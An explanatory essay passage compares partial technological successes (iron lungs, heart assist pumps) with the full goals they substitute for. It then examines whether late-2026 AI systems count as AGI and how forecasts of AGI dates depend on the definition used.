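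Thomas did not accept the iron lung as an answer to polio, because it dealt with the results of the disease and not the disease itself. To make a vaccine, researchers had to discover that there were exactly three types of polio virus and that they could grow each type in tissue culture. Neither discovery came from work on ventilators. Thomas also pointed out that many people who now needed ventilators had lung diseases that doctors still did not understand. He wrote that he was "in flat disagreement" with Maxwell if Maxwell believed that effective treatments would grow out of earlier devices without research into how diseases work.

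Maxwell and Thomas were partly arguing about different goals. Maxwell is right if the goal was to keep paralysed people breathing, because the iron lung was a weak form of the modern ventilator and engineers got from one to the other by improving the machinery. But the iron lung was a partial substitute for a vaccine, and no amount of work on it would have produced one, so Thomas is right if the goal was to end polio.

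Neither shows that the iron lung changed the date of the vaccine. To show a delay, Thomas would have needed evidence that money spent on respirators would otherwise have paid for research on the virus. Such a diversion seems unlikely for polio, since Maxwell's rough estimate of the total cost of respirator treatment in the 1950s is only about $10 million a year. One charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, supported both breathing care and the search for a vaccine, and pictures of children in iron lungs probably helped it raise money for both.

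### Did assist pumps delay the artificial heart?

The artificial heart is a harder test for Maxwell's side because funders did move money from the full goal to the substitute. *The Artificial Heart* (Lubeck and Bunker, 1982) describes a programme that began with great confidence. The surgeon Michael DeBakey thought a successful device might take as little as three years and no more than ten, and by early 1965 the programme had a five-year plan that ended with standards for mass production. But researchers could not build a compact, lasting power source, or find a lining that would flex more than once a second for a decade without cracking or reacting with the blood. In 1974 the programme shifted its emphasis to assist pumps.

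Alnajar and Frazier give a similar reason for the shift. Total hearts were too large and lasted only one and a half to two years, so funding went to LVADs instead. On both accounts, the total heart had problems before it lost its priority, so the diversion did not cause them, though it may have added to the delay after 1974. Much of the money would also have been useful for either device. From 1964 to 1979, the federal heart institute spent about $134 million on contracts, including $65 million on materials and energy systems.

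In May 1988 the same agency, now the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), went further and cancelled four contracts for a battery-powered total heart, each worth $5.6 million over five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Lobbying Blitz Seen Behind Restoring of Funds for Artificial Heart Research* reports that the director, Claude Lenfant, wanted to spend the money on the LVAD because it would be ready much sooner. He also doubted that patients could tolerate a total heart. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Will End Artificial Heart Research Funds*, he said that the device seemed to work well but "the biology didn't work".

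According to the Institute of Medicine's *History and Methods of This Evaluation*, NHLBI also argued that engineers could later apply progress on the LVAD to total artificial hearts, because the two devices faced many of the same barriers. Critics replied that the devices treated different conditions and that both deserved support.

Lenfant restored the money within months, after scientists from the four teams lobbied Congress and senators threatened to make the national health institutes honour existing contracts before awarding new grants. NHLBI later gave three teams between $5 million and $6 million each for another three years of work on total artificial hearts, according to The Gray Sheet's *Artificial heart research*. This was the best-documented diversion of funds, and it was too short to explain much of the delay.

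The later history of the LVAD is also evidence against the idea that a lack of money delayed the total artificial heart. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine expected doctors to have a long-term LVAD with no cable or hose through the skin before the end of the century, and a fully implantable total heart between 2005 and 2010. The LVAD then received more of the attention and nearly all of the sales, but it still needs a cable through the skin. Since engineers have not been able to remove the cable from the simpler and better-supported device, extra money for total hearts would probably not have removed it from them either.

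NHLBI's prediction about shared technology was largely right. Engineers had believed that a spinning pump would damage the blood at more than about 2,500 revolutions a minute, and that its bearings needed a lubricant. In April 1988, a month before Lenfant's decision, surgeons in Houston began using a small temporary assist pump, the Hemopump, which ran at up to 25,000 revolutions a minute without damaging blood. Robert Jarvik, who gave his name to the Jarvik-7 total heart, then spent more than five years perfecting bearings that needed only the flow of blood around them. He used them in an assist pump that surgeons first implanted in 2000.

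Alnajar and Frazier credit the success of such pumps with encouraging engineers to develop single-rotor total hearts such as BiVACOR's. Frazier has a stake in this account because his laboratory worked on the pumps, but he also belonged to one of the teams that lost their total-heart contracts in 1988, so he had reasons to favour both devices. BiVACOR's design also supports the account, since its levitated rotor is much closer to a modern LVAD than to the Jarvik-7. NHLBI's officials probably expected a different kind of help, because the LVAD closest to long-term trials at the time was a beating pump.

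Rotary assist pumps have therefore helped make total hearts more durable, and poor durability was one of the main reasons for the shift in funding. They have helped less with problems specific to replacing both sides of the heart. The first patient also received a BiVACOR heart only 36 years after the Hemopump was first used. A better-funded total-heart programme might have tried a rotary design sooner, but it might also have spent the money on more beating hearts that wore out. On balance, the assist pump probably helped engineers build a better total heart but reduced the number of patients who would need one.

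### An illustration with waiting times

A simple calculation shows how much these effects could matter. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the cases. Suppose that a full goal has the same chance p of success every year until someone achieves it. The median wait, by which time success is as likely as not, is

median wait = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

If a partial success halves the yearly chance, the median wait roughly doubles. If it doubles the yearly chance, the wait roughly halves.

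| Effect of the partial success | Yearly chance | Median wait | Chance of no success in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance | 1.5% | About 46 years | 40% |
| None | 3% | About 23 years | 16% |
| Doubles the chance | 6% | About 11 years | 2% |

A partial success could also do harm at first and help later. Suppose it draws money away for ten years, which halves the yearly chance of reaching the full goal from 3% to 1.5%, and then provides better components, which raise the chance to 6%. The median wait is about 19 years, still shorter than the original 23. The harmful period would have to last about 15 years for the median wait to be as long as the original.

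The last column of the table shows why a single history cannot settle the argument. The US artificial heart programme started more than 60 years ago and has not reached its full goal. This would be surprising if the yearly chance of success had been 6% throughout, but it fits a chance of 1.5% quite well. Nobody knows whether the chance was that low because assist pumps reduced it or because the problem was always that hard.

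### Which partial successes are likely to help?

A partial success can help to reach the full goal if the missing part is the same kind of problem as the part engineers have already solved. Improvements to pumps led to both better ventilators and rotary total hearts. But a polio vaccine required knowledge of a virus, and a better dialysis filter will not produce the kidney's hormones. The same distinction applies to two kinds of quantum computer. Lower gate error rates in a chip like Google's help with both sampling experiments and error correction, so progress on the narrow task can carry over to the full goal. Building a larger D-Wave annealer does not carry over in this way if the full goal includes factoring.

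A partial success may also affect who pays for the missing part. The Institute of Medicine found that up to 1991 the US government had funded virtually all work on artificial hearts, including tests that industry would normally pay for. Manufacturers now earn money from thousands of LVADs a year, but they may prefer improving them to developing a total heart that would compete with them. Insurers may also hesitate, because the Institute expected a total heart to cost about $100,000, twice as much as an assist pump, and estimated that each additional year of life in good health would cost $105,000. Supersonic travel had a worse problem, because the British and French governments paid for Concorde but not for a successor.

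The remaining users also have to matter enough to someone, which depends on how much they stand to lose as well as how many there are. Copenhagen had few patients with bulbar polio, but most of them were dying, and their doctors found a better method before the epidemic ended. People with failure of both ventricles are in similar danger if they cannot get a donor heart or a machine, while travellers without a Concorde lose only a few hours.

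## Do today's AI systems already count as AGI?

The US artificial heart programme began with a stated aim that today's pumps can be compared with, but AGI has no such founding statement. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point to an early definition from 1997. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" AI that can do only a few things, such as play chess. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used in technical papers.

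If AGI meant only AI that isn't limited to one kind of task, engineers achieved it some years ago. ChatGPT and Claude can translate a letter, write a program and plan a holiday, and nobody built them for just one of these tasks. People who say that AGI has not arrived require more than this, and their definitions differ in how much more.

### What the definitions require

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems that only match humans would not qualify. The definition does not exclude physical work or mention cost. Todd takes it to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. That is stricter than the charter, since "most" could mean little more than half.

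In a 2023 paper, which Todd summarises, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems on generality and performance. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks a system can do, including planning and judging its own work. Performance is how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. A "competent AGI" matches the median skilled person, an "expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent system beats everyone, so AGI arrives several times on this scale. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper put existing systems at "emerging AGI", below "competent".

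Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The test covers ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each. Each broad ability includes narrower ones, with sample tasks. To test long-term memory, for example, a user might ask the system to summarise the end of a draft novel that it read the day before. The test has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can do the grading, and two graders may reach different totals.

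| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four on avoiding made-up answers, which counts towards memory retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a form of amnesia. Under the latest-date rule, the weakest ability matters more than the total, and both models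 score zero on their weakest.

Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model a very long *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, or by letting it search for facts it cannot reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. A long context window only partly substitutes for memory, since the model itself does not learn from the experience.

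Many well-educated adults would score below 100 points on the test, because a full score requires mastery of everything on the list. The test is still lenient in leaving out physical skills and most of the specialised knowledge that jobs require.

### The case that AGI is here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI systems already count as AGI. The four researchers, two of them philosophers, start from the informal idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They require breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (doing well in those fields), but not perfection, because people count as generally intelligent even though no one knows everything or can do every job.

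They also sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in an article for their university. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. In one study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations, more often than they chose the real people. The next tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four argue that current models have passed the first two tiers, and that nobody would demand the third from a person.

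They answer most objections by comparing models with people. In reply to the objection that models make things up, they point out that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. They accept that models usually act only when asked, but argue that an oracle that answered every question correctly would still be intelligent.

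Some philosophers thought these answers were too quick. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in new situations, and says the oracle example does not address this. Daniel Story points out that the four define AGI by what people can do, but then dismiss the requirement to control a body, which people can do, as a human-centred bias. He is right about the inconsistency, but the four could fix it by leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as Google DeepMind's researchers did.

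Tim Maudlin's objection, that good answers alone cannot prove intelligence, is harder to answer. He imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. This is a serious point about minds, but it matters less for dating AGI, because a table that did most paid work better than people would satisfy OpenAI's definition and change the economy just as much as a machine that understood what it was doing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article, makes the related complaint that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

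According to Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.

People who sell AI have made the claim too. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself did not declare that it had built AGI. Brockman was suggesting that people might one day look back on Astra as the start of an era.

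Nvidia, OpenAI, and some investors and consultancies have made broadly similar claims that today's systems count as AGI. All of them have a financial interest in AI. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, OpenAI sells models, investors profit when AI companies become more valuable, and consultancies charge other firms for advice on using AI. These interests don't make the claim false, but without a stated test outsiders can't check it, so the announcements add very little to the evidence.

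### The case against

Cotra disagreed with Ball in January 2026, pointing out that people can run a vending machine at a profit and Claude Opus 4.5 could not. She thought AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at using long-term memory flexibly, and that this explained why they could beat experts at short, self-contained tasks but failed more often at long, open-ended projects.

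Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, rejected Huang's statement. He referred to a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, AGI Society reports. They chose the tasks well before Astra existed, so Marcus did not invent a new requirement after seeing what it could do. He also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and many colleagues.

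ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, also declined to call Astra AGI, although Astra had just come close to a perfect score on its newest test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove this ability. ARC Prize needs tests that AI cannot yet pass, so it has some interest in saying that more are necessary. But it had ruled out a perfect score as proof before it knew Astra's result, and it also praised the model generously. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra "a meaningful step change".

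### Why uneven ability makes the label misleading

Todd also says that AGI has not arrived under any of the four well-known definitions he considers. But he thinks it is more accurate to call today's systems *jagged*, meaning superhuman at some tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. In spring 2026, his examples of tasks they did badly included managing a project for more than a few days, navigating websites, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, calibrating their confidence, and playing Pokémon, at which they could not beat children.

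People have strengths and weaknesses too, but their abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly also remember what a colleague said yesterday. An AI system's excellent result on one task is much weaker evidence that it will do well on another. Suppose two systems each score 50 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. One gets 5 out of 10 for every ability, so it is mediocre at everything. The other gets full marks for five abilities and zero for the rest. It may be extremely useful, but it cannot do any job that also requires one of the missing five.

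*AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, tries to keep the term "AGI" while accepting that AI's abilities are uneven. It proposes "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the name. Such a system has to think, plan, achieve goals and be flexible enough to make a real attempt at most human tasks. The post claims that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 already met these criteria. Attempting a task is a much lower bar than doing it well, so AI can meet this definition years before it meets OpenAI's.

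Commenters disagreed about whether such a threshold was useful. One argued that an AI is narrow if there is even one computer task that ordinary people can do and it cannot. That seems too strict, because nearly everyone is unable to do some task that most other people can. Another commenter used the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers walking up a mountain into a cloud, who may never agree on when they entered it but at some point still have to rope themselves together.

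*AGI is Here* was meant to alarm people into acting, but Todd worries that calling today's systems AGI could have the opposite effect. If people hear that AGI has arrived and see that daily life has hardly changed, they may conclude that AGI was never very important.

### What Astra's two scores mean

ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, in the spring of 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another.

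The set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software compressed long histories so they still fit. Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Even at the setting with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result without the adapter.

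The last 37 points of Astra's score depended on the set-up, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, but the headline understates the model's contribution. Without OpenAI's memory features, Astra still scored about 146 times as high as GPT-5.5. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, which is a good reason to rely on outside tests where they exist.

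ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a job might prefer the Provider Adapter, because an employer would use whatever memory features the product has. People playing the games also remember their earlier reasoning. Before Astra, Todd responded to the claim that AI was already intelligent enough for AGI and only needed better supporting software. He argued that if nobody had built that software, nobody had built AGI. OpenAI has since built such software for these games.

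The result also met part of ARC Prize's own definition. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay clearly ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. But the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, so the result doesn't show whether Astra could learn *any* human skill.

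### Longer and messier work

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success rate at a task length of 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The task length for an 80% success rate was only about 3 hours.

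If the model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, an 80% success rate on 3-hour tasks would imply about 30% on 16-hour tasks, since 0.8 to the power of 16/3 is 0.30. The measured rate at 16 hours is at least 50%. Task length therefore doesn't fully explain the model's failures, and it probably fails some fairly short tasks for other reasons, which is another sign of uneven ability. Someone has to check even the 3-hour tasks, because one in five will be wrong and nobody knows in advance which.

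AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which are similarly mixed. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It scored lower on two tests closer to office work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asks whether the model is as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He concludes that it is "almost" AGI. The model turned a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console and wrote six games for it after a single request, apparently without any public instructions to follow.

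Mollick also asked Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take only 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas, read public records from 201 local governments, and planned a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before Fable tried to run the business, so his trial does not settle Cotra's question about the vending machine.

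Mollick then had Fable do original research. Fable found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, with no similar rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the result was close to a real contribution, but the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Fable was also asked to register its methods publicly in advance but did not, and no person has fully checked the results. When Mollick asked for a website about a poetry course, the first version was accurate but dull, and Fable did not notice it was dull until he complained. These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. Still, they suggest that poor judgement is now a bigger weakness than factual errors.

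In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has verified the proof. If so, AI has arguably reached the highest tier that Chen, Belkin and colleagues described, at least in mathematics and with a human partner. The article also notes that people still choose the research questions and supply the initial strategies.

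Elon Musk, whose company develops the AI model Grok, responded by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). In the same month, *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reported the proof but judged that AIs were still "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, *AI #197* described OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. Zvi's judgements are partly a matter of taste, but they suggest that a newer model need not be better at everything.

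The best results also come from different systems, so together they do not show that any one system is an AGI. AGI Society notes that a proposed solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, came from an unreleased OpenAI model and not from Astra.

### Which requirements remain

| Requirement | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, reading and mathematics | Met | GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 |
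| Learning a new, simple game as efficiently as people | Met, if memory features count | Astra scored 99.9% with them and 62.7% without |
| Operating a computer | Partly met | Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Working alone on long tasks | Partly met | Claude Mythos Preview: 16 hours or more at 50% success, 3 hours at 80% |
| Learning from experience over weeks or months | Mostly unmet | GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing memories; newer systems rely on workarounds |
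| Noticing its own mistakes and poor choices | Partly met | Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Doing most paid work better than people | Unmet | No test or record of use shows it |
| Physical skills | Unmet | No car drives itself in all conditions |

By these results, current AI is a weak-form arrival of AGI. Whether it counts as AGI depends on which of the remaining requirements the definition includes.

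Much of the argument is about that choice of words. Chen, Belkin and colleagues could agree with Todd about every test result and still give a different answer, because they compare a model with one ordinary person and he compares it with a skilled person in each field. Todd's comparison is more useful for predicting effects on jobs, since employers hire people who are good at the work. LeCun's reply to Musk is also partly about wording, because most definitions of AGI leave out driving and other physical skills.

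Ball and Cotra have a more factual disagreement, about whether the same model met the same OpenAI definition. "Most economically valuable work" is vague, but researchers could have AI systems and experienced workers do a representative sample of jobs and compare the results. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much stronger than the model Ball and Cotra discussed, so such a comparison might now come closer to supporting Ball's view. But in November, Zvi's *AI #195* still treated AI that could do all remote work as something that might arrive.

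The dispute about memory is factual as well. Hendrycks and colleagues expected workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Astra's results show that such workarounds can work extremely well within a game, but a new employee has to learn from months of corrections and remember them. If better notes and longer context windows are enough for that, developers can reach the full goal by improving what they already have; otherwise, they will need a model that keeps learning after training.

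Cotra would rather replace the term "AGI" with an event that is harder to argue about, the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population. These AI systems could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine materials, make chips and build the robots to do all of this. People still do much of this work, and the usual definitions of AGI all require far less.

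## How far does the forecast date of AGI depend on the definition?

Forecast dates for AGI range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they define AGI differently. In one survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 56 years apart.

### Two questions on one website

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events and can revise their forecasts at any time. Two of its questions, both open since 2020, are about general AI. About 1,800 people have forecast when "weakly general AI" will arrive, and about 1,900 have forecast when the "first general AI system" will. Both questions require a single system to pass four tests.

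| What the system must do | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Pass for a person | A conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour conversation with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it |
| Answer questions | At least 90% on Winograd schemas | At least 90% on average across a wide range of subjects |
| Solve problems | SAT mathematics at the level of the 75th percentile of students, from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
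| Act | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari |

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest. To win its silver medal, a program had to make judges mistake it for a person in a typed conversation, and no program ever did. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to understand. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The SAT is an American university entrance exam.

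The biggest difference between the questions is that the full one requires an AI to build a model car by controlling a robot. An AI that could not do this would fail the full question even if it did every office job in the world. The full question also sets a higher human standard, because its tests only have to be possible for some people, whereas a typical university-educated person should find the weak question's tests easy.

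An early version of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used almost the same tests but called a system that passed them AGI, without the qualifier "weakly". Anyone who quotes an old forecast from this question as a date for AGI is quoting a forecast of the easier of the two events.

The full question has also changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, preserves an older wording that required at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average. The version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. Under the latest-date rule, one weak subject could have delayed the whole result, so removing the 75% minimum made the question easier to satisfy without any change in AI.

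The weak question also includes a test that the full one lacks, the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A robotic system could build the Ferrari before anyone tried it on the game, so in principle the "first general AI system" could arrive before "weakly general AI".

### Why the weak date moved later

The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months later, and 23 August 2028 by July 2026. Over those 11 months the date moved 16 months later, although AI models improved a great deal. The median date for full general AI hardly moved. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it was July 2032 in August 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026.

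Some of the slip in the weak date can be explained without any change of opinion about AI. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance to dates before 5 June 2030. If their probability is spread evenly within each quarter of the distribution, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. If the weak definition had not been met by then and forecasters only removed that 36%, their new median would be around the middle of 2029. The original forecast reached 68% at that date, which splits the remaining 64% in half.

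The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier than that. On this rough calculation, forecasters had become more optimistic about the remaining years even as their median moved later. The result depends on how the probability is spread, and people joined and left the question in the meantime, but a later median does not necessarily mean that progress disappointed forecasters.

The tests are another likely reason. Developers have little to gain from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, when customers and rivals pay attention to newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3. The early wording of the SAT test also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train large models on text from the internet, which probably contains many more. To satisfy a strict reading, a developer would have to remove the exams and convince others that it had done so, and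 would gain little beyond settling a question on a forecasting website.

The conversation test is closer to being settled, since judges in one study picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. But someone would still have to decide whether that study was similar enough to the Loebner contest. A forecaster who thinks today's models could pass all four tests may still give a late date, because she doubts that anyone will run the tests together on one system.

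Under the rules, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria is also enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts of his choice vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later.

The slip has since reversed. A copy of the list on Metaculus that appears to date from late October 2026 gives 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September may have contributed. The newer forecast for weakly general AI puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026. If the copy is from October, that date had already passed. This makes sense under the backdating rule, because some forecasters may think that a system already in use will eventually qualify.

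### How much one requirement can matter

Suppose that AGI has four requirements, and that developers have an 80% chance of meeting each of them by a given date. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A looser definition might accept any three of the four requirements. The chance of meeting exactly three is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 0.41, the same as the chance of meeting all four, so the chance of meeting at least three is about 0.82. But if the requirements are either all met or all missed, both definitions have a 0.80 chance of being met.

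| | All four requirements | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| All or none | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Relaxing the definition by one requirement doubles the probability in one case and changes nothing in the other.

In the full question, the three tests that need no robot are probably closely linked, because a better language model should help with conversation, general knowledge and programming at once. Assembling a model car also depends on robot hands and experience with physical objects, so a forecaster has more reason to treat it separately. Removing the car test would probably move the median forecast earlier by much more than removing the programming test.

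### The gap between two medians

In the October figures, the medians of the two questions are about three years and two months apart. We can't infer from this gap how long after weak AGI forecasters expect full AGI, as an invented example with three equally likely futures shows.

| Future | Weak AGI | Full AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2040 | 13 years |
| B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

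The median dates for weak AGI and full AGI are 2029 and 2036, seven years apart, but the median gap between the two is only one year. The median dates come from different futures, B and C, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap in either future. The difference between the average dates does equal the average gap, and here both are five years.

Metaculus has also asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer is 28.1 months. Adding this to the weak median of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Part of the explanation is that the sum of two medians need not be the median of the sum. Only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and they may expect faster progress than the 1,900 who answered the full question. The definitions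 could also allow this order, since an AI might become superintelligent at science before anyone showed that it could assemble a toy Ferrari.

For the first general AI system, the forecasters' uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the medians. The middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a range of more than eight years. Manifold's expected date for the same question is in 2036, but that is an average, which a small chance of a very late date can pull far beyond the median.

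### Forecasts under other definitions

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its most recent results appeared in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives the corresponding dates from earlier surveys as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

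The survey's forecast for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098. This is strange because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should not need another 56 years to be able to do every job. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but suggest that the definitions and the way the questions were asked explain part of it. Respondents may think of occupations they would not want a machine to have, or of how slowly employers change, even though the question is about what is possible.

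The gap appears in more than one year's survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gives 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The date for all tasks moved by 19 years over an eight-year period that included the release of ChatGPT, but changing the wording of the question made about three times as much difference. These surveys are therefore better evidence of how opinion is moving than of any particular date. Only about 10% of those invited replied in the latest round, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

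The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, summarises the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

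Both dates come with a condition that people often leave out when they quote them. The experts first gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The year 2050 is their median on the assumption that this happens. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

so the date by which AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050. This is only approximate, since it combines the median answers to two questions, but it is closer to what the panel believes than a plain "AGI in 2050".

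The panel may be too cautious about the near future. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, within days of the survey's end. That is one measurement of one model, and an error about the next few months does not show that the panel is wrong about decades. It is still a reason to suspect that some of the panel's later dates are also too late.

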